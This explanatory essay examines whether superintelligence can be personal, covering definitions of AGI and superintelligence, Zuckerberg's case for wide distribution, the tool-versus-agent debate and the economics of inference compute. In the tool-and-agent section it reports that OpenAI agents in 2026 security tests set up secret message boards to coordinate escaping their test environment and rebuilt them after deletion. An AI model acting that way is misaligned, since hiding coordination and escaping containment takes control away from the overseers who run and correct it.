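# Can Superintelligence Be Personal? Deployment, Control and Effects of AI Systems That Broadly Exceed Human Ability

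## What it means for an AI system to exceed human ability broadly

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work, including mathematics, medicine, strategy and persuasion. Many of the largest AI companies want to build one. Some of them describe it as something every person will have, and Meta calls its version "personal superintelligence". Whether a superintelligence could belong to one person depends first on how far it must exceed human ability to count as one, and people have used the term for very different levels of ability.

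### AGI, the lower rung

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser treats breadth and level of ability separately. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but can do little else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything that people can put into words. For that reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks they were already AGI. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, thinks AGI still does not exist, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet to learn what it knows.

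In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that researchers have never agreed on one. A survey of the forecasting literature, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to the lack of a shared definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". Some forecasters set a much higher bar, requiring a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, so people who agree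 on what GPT-6 Astra can do could still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes his definition, which covers any intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess.

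Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on jobs that can be split into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice at any speed, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

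The three forms of superintelligence suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner. Bostrom thought the differences would matter less in the long run, since any one form could eventually build the other two.

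The idea of a personal assistant fits some kinds of superintelligence better than others. A speed superintelligence working for someone might resemble a single, extremely fast secretary, while a collective one would be more like a staff.

### A test set at the size of an organisation

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed a much more demanding yardstick. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, begin from a formal measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom are among the paper's authors. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is a weighted sum over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate:

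Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the reward the agent can expect to earn on the task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks carry more weight. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but intelligence measured this way is a continuum with no natural step at or above the human level, so anyone who wants a threshold has to choose where to put it.

Genewein and colleagues use a median human as the benchmark for AGI. Their benchmark for superintelligence is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligent system must reliably outperform such a group on virtually all tasks, and it should also finish sooner, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. If the group had 20,000 experts, the system would have to outdo 200,000 years of expert work in about a year.

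The definition limits the human experts to technology from 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, the standard for comparison would keep rising, and in the extreme case the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans could add nothing to its performance. They decided against it, partly because the phrase "human obsolescence" could wrongly suggest that people would have no role left, when they would still have to direct such a system towards results they found worthwhile.

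Nobody could run this test, because it would mean locking away twenty thousand experts for ten years, with laptops from 2010, for every problem of interest. The paper calls its definitions informal and uses the numbers to convey scale, likening the comparison group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. That scale matters a great deal for the idea of a personal superintelligence. An assistant that combined the skills of the world's best doctor, lawyer and tutor would be extraordinary, but it would still fall well short of superintelligence. Under the paper's definitions, expert-level ability across the board sits somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

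Developers can therefore use similar words to promise everyone two different things. One is a very good helper, an adviser better than any human adviser. The other is a superintelligence in DeepMind's sense, which would give each customer the output of a large organisation. Large organisations not only give advice but also develop drugs, move prices, fight lawsuits and design weapons. Genewein and colleagues also allow that one superintelligence may consist of millions of copies acting in parallel rather than a single helper.

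### Weyl's contrary usage

Using organisations as the benchmark raises the question of whether they are already superintelligent. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, says they are. In a talk at Harvard in November 2025, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because all of them can do things that no human can do alone. One of his examples was kaizen, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement in factories. Managers gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers became better at improving their own step of it, although no one on the line understood the whole car. In a later lecture, according to Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*, he said "we are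 the superintelligence" and described AI as one more part of these collective systems. The essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that the explosion is already under way in groups of people and AI agents working together.

Bostrom's definition of "collective superintelligence" excludes today's corporations. According to an EA Forum entry on the term, he reserved it for a system whose performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", and today's corporations are themselves current cognitive systems. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* gives examples of their limits. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at a second per move. Einstein discovered general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists would probably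 have failed to.

This is partly a disagreement over a word, and the machine sense is more useful for judging what developers promise, since they are promising something that does not exist yet. But Weyl also makes an engineering argument that AI systems built apart from people are dangerous, because they lack the feedback that keeps a larger system stable, and less useful, because they have no place in how people produce things. His examples, which include corporations and democracies, also bear on the word "personal", because none of them is purely personal. Even when one family owns a corporation outright, its decisions affect workers, customers and rivals, and a democracy cannot belong to one person.

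### The parts of an assistant

The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. A clinic that downloads a model with freely available weights can run it on its own computer without an internet connection. A patient who uses a chatbot on a phone usually has only a connection to a company that holds the weights.

An instance is one running copy of a model. If two people ask the same chatbot for advice, they are talking to two instances of the same weights.

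Running a model takes computing power, called inference compute to distinguish it from the compute used in training. Renaming a file takes very little, while a night-long search for security holes in a large program can take a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the company's list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Two people with access to the same model weights may therefore get very different amounts of work out of them.

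A personal agent is an AI system that acts continuously for one user through the accounts and devices the user connects. When an airline cancels a flight, the agent might read the email, rebook the seat with the user's card and move the next morning's meeting before the user wakes up.

### What systems could do by December 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had solved problems that whole fields had failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues list, among other feats, a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. They also list the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft fixes. AGI Society records that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels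 of ARC-AGI-3, where players must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model's successor scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost.

AI systems did less well at ordinary work. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Models were particularly weak at judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains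 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a harsher conclusion from company data. He calculates that agents required to succeed four times out of five could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, whereas extrapolations from benchmarks suggested many hours. His figure for OpenAI includes his own adjustments and depends heavily on the 80% threshold; the same company's agents finished nearly half of the jobs that take a person half a morning. Still, his complaint about benchmarks is fair. Test designers favour tasks that a computer can mark, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that in real workplaces it is often unclear what needs doing or whether it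 has been done well.

Measured against DeepMind's definition, this record is very uneven. A machine arguably met the standard on the Navier–Stokes problem, since mathematicians had worked on it for far longer than ten years. But the definition covers virtually all tasks, and a system that fails at most full-day assignments inside the company that built it is a long way from matching 200,000 years of expert work on any chosen subject. It is harder to say how fast the gap is closing. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because AI helped with the research, though he also cites economists who attribute much of the speedup to higher spending. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic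 redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

### Three senses of "private"

Suppose someone builds such a system and gives everybody access to it. Calling it personal could mean that it is deployed privately, on equipment that serves one user. It could mean that the user controls it, and that nobody else decides what it will and will not do. Or it could mean that its effects fall only on the user, and not on people who had no say. With more familiar machines, one of these can easily be true without the others.

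A pocket calculator is private in every sense. Its owner carries it, no one else can change how it multiplies, and using it to add up a grocery bill doesn't affect anyone else.

A car's owner decides where it goes, but everyone along the road is exposed to the exhaust, the noise and the risk of a collision. When enough people drive, they all sit in a traffic jam that no single driver caused. The owner's control can also be incomplete. If the manufacturer can change the car's software remotely, it has some control over the car even while the car is parked in the owner's driveway.

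With a power grid it is nearly the other way round. No household has a grid of its own: the same power stations and lines serve a whole region, and an operator decides whom to cut off when supplies run short. Yet what a family does with the current, reading by a lamp or boiling an egg, mostly stays inside the house. (A freezing evening when every family turns up the heating is another matter, because then the whole grid may fail.)

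An AI model running on a laptop at home would be privately deployed and mostly privately controlled, but what its owner did with it might still affect other people. The size of those effects would depend on what the model could do. A calculator's effects stay with its owner largely because it can do so little, and a system with the output of a large corporation would not have that limit.

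## The claim that superintelligence can be personal

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has made the case for personal superintelligence in three texts. The first, from July 2025, mostly described a product. By August 2026, he was also arguing that giving everyone a superintelligence was the safest option.

### Three texts in about a year

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would bring a personal superintelligence to everyone. It would help people reach their goals, make things and be better friends, often through glasses that could see and hear what the wearer saw and heard. He wrote that unnamed rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output".

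Zuckerberg's post was only 616 words long, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (Karpf, 2025), and it contained no theory of safety. Zuckerberg mentioned safety only as a reason for Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open source", meaning which models anyone could download and alter. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, called the vision "decidedly micro" because it was about individuals rather than society.

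Zuckerberg's *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026) appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he now called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and asked whether superintelligence would belong to a few institutions or to everyone. In a newspaper interview published the next day, he said it was "literally impossible" for one benevolent superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once (Knapp, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*, 2026).

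Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg signed on 10 August, expands the newspaper article to about 6,500 words and gives the fullest version of the argument. In it, everyone would have an agent working around the clock on their health, career, finances and hobbies. Zuckerberg's own agent watches him exercise and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends. The essay proposes wide distribution of AI as the main answer to terrorism, tyranny and the loss of human control over AI. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

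Meta would gain if governments accepted this argument. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* points out that Zuckerberg's policy proposals, including faster construction of data centres and legal protection for training models on the output of rivals' models, match the company's commercial interests. Meta was also behind Anthropic and OpenAI at the time, and Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg says U.S. should accelerate AI development, not restrict it* notes that any general limit on the speed of development could have locked in their lead. These are good reasons to check the argument closely, though they don't show that it is wrong.

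### The argument in four steps

Zuckerberg does not number his premises, but his argument of August 2026 comes down to this:

1. People hold different values, and their interests often conflict.
2. Any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, provided that none of them has far more power than the rest.
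4. The safest course is therefore to give superintelligence to as many people as possible.

The first step is plainly true. The trouble starts with what Zuckerberg infers from it.

Suppose a town owns one empty lot. Ana would most like a park there, then homes, then a data centre. Ben would like homes, then a data centre, then a park. Chloe would like a data centre, then a park, then homes. Whatever the town builds, two of the three will agree on something they would have preferred. If it builds the park, Ben and Chloe would both have preferred the data centre. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of modest fairness conditions. Greater intelligence would not change that, so Zuckerberg is right that no system could be perfectly aligned with everybody.

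But giving Ana, Ben and Chloe an assistant each would not solve the problem either. The assistants might find a compromise that nobody had thought of, such as homes with a garden on the roof. If they didn't, the town would still have only one lot and would have to put some people's wishes above others'. Conflicting values are a problem for every method of making a shared decision, including bargaining between billions of private systems.

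People already have ways of living with decisions that cannot please everyone. The losing side in a lawsuit can usually accept the result if it had a fair hearing under the same rules as the winner, can appeal, and can vote for politicians who promise to change the law. A single AI system could in principle work under similar institutions, with an elected body setting its rules, courts hearing complaints about it, and voters able to replace the people in charge. It might be impossible to make a superintelligence obey such institutions, but people would face that control problem even if they all agreed about values.

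The second step is correct if "benevolent to everyone" means giving all people what they want, but by that standard no government, judge or parent has ever been benevolent either. The argument does not rule out a system that is benevolent in the sense of giving everyone's interests fair weight. Zuckerberg does have a strong case against a system whose makers choose its values and cannot be overruled by anyone else.

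Zuckerberg himself relies on some shared values. In Meta's essay he accepts legal and safety limits on what agents may do for their users. He also writes that the leading AI systems must "encode our values", meaning those of the United States and other democracies, and that Meta should distribute these systems around the world. A user in a country with other traditions would then receive a personal assistant with some of these values already built in.

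### Whether competing interests produce safety

Zuckerberg's model for the third step is western democracy, where people and institutions "naturally check and balance each other". Competition does restrain people in a democracy, but within rules that all the competitors share. A legislature can refuse a president money because a constitution gives it the budget, and a company that sues a rival expects both of them to obey the court. Without shared rules, two families with competing interests and roughly equal power can end up in a blood feud.

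Platformer's column makes this point with the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which a single ruling family with dragons enforces a brutal peace, and a war between two dragon-owning factions ruins the country. The story is not evidence, but it illustrates how spreading a weapon more evenly can make things worse as well as better. The column also objects that Zuckerberg never explains how a balance of power would deal with an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. He does propose some measures against biological attacks, including tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. But he would wait for harmful examples to emerge before changing the overall strategy, and the first one could do irreversible harm.

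The worry about concentration is still serious. The same column, though hostile, calls concentrated AI power "terrifying". Zuckerberg argues that it would be most dangerous for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no outside system could then check what they did. Whether wide access makes a society safer overall depends on what attackers and defenders could each do with the same model, and on whether one self-improving system could outgrow all the others, a possibility Zuckerberg himself raises.

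### The choices he leaves out

Even if a balance of power is safer than a monopoly, it doesn't follow that everyone should have a superintelligence. Zuckerberg reaches that conclusion by considering only two possibilities. He asks whether superintelligence will be "restricted to a few institutions" or become "a tool that empowers everyone". His thought experiments about lawyers, computer security and business all compare a world where one party has superintelligence with one where everybody does.

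Many arrangements fall between the two. A government could run a system as a public service, as some cities run their own waterworks. Several companies could compete under one regulator, as airlines do. Developers could release most abilities to everyone and reserve a few, such as help with altering viruses, for licensed laboratories. Countries could also agree not to build a superintelligence until they knew how to control one, so no institution would have one before then.

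Zuckerberg's actual proposals lie somewhere in this middle ground. He would give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing its models, and encourages other developers to adopt similar structures. He wants the government to receive partly trained models so that it can fix weaknesses in important computer systems before the public gets the finished version. He would also like several leading developers with different values to check one another. These are proposals for a regulated industry with wide access, but some could work just as well if the public never had access to the most powerful models.

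His rivals' position also differs from the one he attacks. *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" the development of AI. A slower pace could lead to one system or to many. Zuckerberg can fairly answer that safety rules often protect whoever is already ahead. Some commentators agreed with him that the alarm had gone too far. The Week's *Meta* quotes Adam Thierer, writing in National Review, who welcomed the essay's optimism and denied that all AI is so dangerous that developers must keep it behind closed doors. That is a good argument against closing everything, but it doesn't establish that every ability of a superintelligence should be open to everyone.

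### Equal access and equal power

Zuckerberg promises everyone "free or affordable access", which is much less than equal power. Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and auction additional computing power, so that it goes to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". In an auction, the most valuable use is the one someone will pay the most for. If a hedge fund bids $10 for an hour of computing to refine a trade, and a patient with a rare disease can afford only $5 to look for a treatment, the fund gets the hour. Few private customers could afford as much AI as OpenAI's researchers already use.

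Other parts of the plan are deliberately unequal. Zuckerberg wants the police and the armed forces to have more computing power than ordinary users, and in some cases better models, because he thinks those who defend society must always have the upper hand. He supports American export controls on AI chips, which make computing power scarcer for developers in countries such as China. He also writes that a lead of even two months over competitors is "incredibly valuable". If so, developers and the government would gain an advantage over the public by having each new model first.

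Access also depends on internet connections and digital skills, which Meta cannot simply hand out. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, who work at a university in Singapore, write in the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* that Singapore's government is among the best prepared in the world for AI, but that connections and skills are much patchier elsewhere in Southeast Asia. They add that distributing AI through one company may increase that company's power as well as its users'.

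Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, makes a similar objection even though he shares Zuckerberg's stated goal. He argues that a balance of power among a system's users is different from power over the system itself. Shimabukuro (2026) quotes his comparison of the plan to "home ownership in a company town". A miner in such a town might own his house, but the mining company would own the road to it and the only shop, and would pay the wages that covered his mortgage. According to Yank-Jacobs, Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's computing power.

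Zuckerberg's best answer to Goertzel is open-weight models. On the day he released the essay, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta cannot switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. But someone with a laptop would still be at a disadvantage against an organisation that could rent a data centre and run a larger model.

### Three meanings of "personal"

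"Personal" can mean that each person directs their own superintelligence, that the consequences of using it stay with that person, or simply that everyone has access to one.

Zuckerberg's safety argument requires that people both have access to superintelligent assistants and control what the assistants do. Access alone would not create a balance of power, because if Meta decided what a billion assistants would and would not do, they would only add to Meta's power. Zuckerberg therefore defines alignment as helping each person pursue their own goals.

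The argument requires each assistant's work to affect people other than its user, because otherwise it could not restrain anyone. A tenant's assistant can restrain a landlord only by changing what happens to the landlord, for example by finding an illegal charge in the lease and getting the money back. The same applies to banks, employers and governments. On Zuckerberg's account, people will be safe because everyone's superintelligence can affect everyone else.

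Much of the idea's appeal comes from uses that hardly affect anyone outside the user's household. Zuckerberg writes that people should decide "what matters in their own lives", and his examples include monitoring his sleep and baking with his daughter. But in the same essay he expects small groups of people with agents to run companies "at significant scale", which would affect competitors, suppliers and neighbours. In response to the 2025 post, Karpf had already objected that people were using AI to make deepfake pornography and harass others, which mostly harms people other than the user.

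The argument from conflicting values is therefore strongest where people's choices barely affect one another. If Ana and Ben disagree about what to cook, each can cook something different. The argument from checks and balances is about cases where one person's actions significantly affect another, who then has some claim to a say in them.

### Tools and agents

How far each person could direct a superintelligence depends partly on whether it would be a tool or an agent. Researchers debated this long before Meta had a superintelligence project. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example of a tool, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has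 no goal of its own.

Karnofsky's tool calculates which action would score best on some measure, such as driving time, then shows the user that action, its likely results and some alternatives. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that even an extremely capable AI could work like a tool. People would not first have to work out how to give it exactly the right goals, because they would read its suggestions and decide for themselves.

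Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he called Karnofsky's proposal a "planning Oracle". He objected mainly that people can check a driving route by looking at it but could not check a plan for an unfamiliar technology that way. The plan might have millions of consequences, and the system would have to pick a few to show. To pick the ones that mattered, it would need a good model of what people care about, which was the difficulty Karnofsky had hoped to avoid.

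The writer Gwern Branwen made a different argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expected agents to outcompete tools even if tools were safer. A trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to one that doesn't wait. He argued that agents should also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which experiments to run or which data to study next will learn faster than one that can't.

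Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, proposed an alternative to both the single tool and the single agent in his 2019 report on "Comprehensive AI Services". He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some would develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could do, although none would need long-term goals about the world. In this picture, a personal assistant would mainly direct each request to the right service.

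By late 2026 one part of the debate had been settled, because developers had gone beyond tools and built agents. Zuckerberg still calls superintelligence "a tool that empowers everyone", but he promises an agent that works day and night, and in September 2026 Meta released one of the first popular personal assistants of this kind. Branwen's economic argument has held up well. Karnofsky was also right that a system could be very general without being much of an agent, since the early language models could discuss almost any subject but pursued no projects between questions. But he had also acknowledged that it would be fairly easy to turn a tool into an agent, and developers soon did.

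It is less clear whether a very capable agent will keep to the job it has been given. According to Platformer, OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards during security tests in the summer of 2026 to coordinate their escape from the test environment, and set them up again after the company deleted them. Nobody had asked them to do this. This doesn't prove that the agents had lasting goals of their own, since they may have been taking an assigned task much too far. Companies sell AI for limited jobs, as Drexler expected, but they mostly use a few very general models instead of the large collection of specialised ones he proposed.

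The shift from tools to agents matters for the idea of a personal superintelligence even if the agents behave well. Someone using a tool directs it almost automatically, because they make each decision, while someone with an agent sets a goal and finds out later what the agent did. If the agent could do as much as the tens of thousands of experts in DeepMind's definition, its owner could not keep up with its work. A person who spent eight hours a day checking the work of 20,000 experts would have about a second and a half for each expert.

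## Deployment: one system running as many copies

A user's phone does very little of the work of running a personal agent. It sends each request to a data centre, where a set of chips holding one copy of the model's weights processes it together with requests from hundreds of other people. The agent is personal largely because it draws on a file of notes about its user.

### How one model serves many people

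Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6 as an example in its calculations. Kimi K2.6 was then the most capable open-weight model on an index kept by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes and fit easily in the memory of a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips.

The rack handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole request at once and stores its intermediate results. Then it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it moves all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory to the processors, which takes a little under a thousandth of a second. If only one person were using the rack, the processors would spend nearly all of that time waiting. But the rack can use the same transfer of weights to write the next token for every other waiting user. Each extra user therefore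 adds very little delay until there are about 870 of them. Beyond that, the processors are fully occupied, and more users slow one another down.

The figure of 870 is for requests of 8,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article. At 25,000 tokens, it falls to 130. An agent that has to keep a month of its user's email in its context is therefore much more expensive to run than a chatbot that answers one question.

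The system keeps each user's intermediate results separate, so Ana's conversation doesn't leak into Ben's even when the same rack is generating replies to both. When Ana closes the app, her assistant exists only as stored text, such as her allergies, her sister's name and how she likes to sign her emails. The next morning, the software adds the relevant notes to her first request, and whichever rack has room runs her assistant.

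Meta promises a "fully private mode" in which even Meta could not see what a user tells the agent. That would make the notes private, but Ana would still share the weights and chips with everyone else, and Meta would still decide how much computing power her requests received.

### Why copying favours whoever runs the fleet

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones, all of which grow with computing power. Any user can benefit from some of them. A model can read several books in seconds, think faster or explore more possibilities at once if it has more chips, and hold far more in working memory than a person can. Ana gets as much of this as her allotment of computing power allows.

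The remaining advantages are much more useful to someone with many machines. An AI system can move from one computer to another. It can make perfect copies of itself, including everything it has learned since training, and start or stop them as needed. The copies can share their experience directly, while people would have to write a textbook or teach a class to share theirs.

Suppose Ana's agent spends a week finding out how a particular insurer handles claims. This will help Ana the next time she makes a claim. The company running the fleet could also make ten thousand copies of the experienced agent that afternoon, or train its next model on what the agent found. Ana may well gain from this arrangement, because her assistant will also have learned from millions of other people's problems. But the company chooses which lessons to keep and what work the copies do, and it may use some copies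 for its own purposes.

### Whether many copies add up to more than one

Copies are an advantage only if they can work together. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether MoltBook, a social network that then had more than two million AI agents as members, was collectively smarter than its individual members. The researchers added their own agents, disguised as ordinary users, to post tasks that other members could answer or ignore.

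The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On MoltBook, at least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the overall conclusion of the discussion was right for 0.14%. These rates were low mainly because 98.4% of the posts got no comments. Even on the 35 questions that got comments, the discussions got 8.6% right, while the two models alone got 14.3% and 20.0%. More than three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often just praise for an interesting question.

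To find out where the agents were failing, Li and colleagues then gave them easier tasks. They posted 103 school arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts scattered among several comments. Ninety-three got no reply from the other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempted answers were correct. In the simplest task, an agent only had to read a number and post the next one in the sequence. Thirty-five of the 50 posts got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, and only six of those continued the count correctly.

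So the agents could often combine information but seldom did. Because nobody had asked them to cooperate, the experiment provides little evidence about how agents behave when someone organises them. The models were also much less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of AI agents coordinated by the company's staff. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, all able to send messages within the group. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, and moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes when it began to look promising. They used Codex, the company's programming agent, to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished after about 88 hours.

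OpenAI did not report a comparable run without this coordination, so the stronger model may account for most of the result. Still, the contrast with MoltBook suggests that coordination matters. A company can instruct ten thousand copies to work on one problem, but a billion personal agents running errands for their own users won't combine this way unless someone gives them a reason and a method. Genewein and colleagues think prices and auctions might coordinate them, much as markets coordinate strangers. They also leave open how much copies of a single model can gain from working together, since human groups benefit from having members who know different things.

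### One person's share of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that if all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in place at the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate between 500 million tokens a second for agents that carry long histories and 20 billion for short questions. Divided equally among everyone on earth, that would be between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month each, or roughly 5,000 to 230,000 a day. Epoch expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would raise the daily share to about 17,000 to 790,000 tokens at the end of 2026.

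That is between a long short story and about half a dozen novels of text a day. It would be plenty for planning a holiday, checking a lease or getting help with algebra.

The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens. Someone using only an equal share of the world's chips would need between 450 and 21,000 years to repeat it. OpenAI's agents used the shares of between 45,000 and two million people for three and a half days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents turned the proof of that theorem into a form a computer can check, using about six billion tokens in a little under two weeks. Even this smaller project would take one person at least 20 years on an equal share.

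These figures are rough. The GB200 and GB300 chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so counting the rest could make everyone's share up to two and a half times as large. Capacity for running agents may also be growing faster than Epoch expected. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest increase at 4.6-fold. On the other hand, OpenAI's unreleased model may need much more computing power per token than Kimi K2.6, and developers use many of their chips for training, but none of these corrections is large enough to change the estimate from centuries to weeks.

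The actual distribution is far from equal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Epoch estimates that Meta's employees were already using about a million output tokens a day each, more than each person would get from an equal split under even the most generous assumptions.

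Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, serve smaller companies or run open-weight models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. If the two started with a fifth of the total and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast.

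### What happens as costs fall

All the agents OpenAI set to work on famous problems that week wrote about 300 billion tokens. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calculates that this work would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes part comes to about $6.5 million at the same rate. Some important results cost much less. In an earlier post, Willison (2026) describes ten mathematical problems that OpenAI solved for less than $2,000 each, after at least a decade without progress on the main question. He notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

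The expensive results should get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, better hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms get three times as much out of the same computing. Together that makes 4.5, which they round down to a fourfold fall in cost each year.

| | Cost now | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very large run | $1 billion | $244,000 | $15,000 | $950 |
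| The Navier–Stokes run | $6.5 million | $1,600 | $100 | $6 |

The second row applies the same rate to Willison's price. If that rate held, a teenager in 2036 could repeat one of the most famous achievements of 2026 for the price of a sandwich. Since 2023, prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, partly because companies have competed for customers. Ten more years is a long time to extend any trend, but Genewein and colleagues argue that today's abilities would become cheap and common even if their estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

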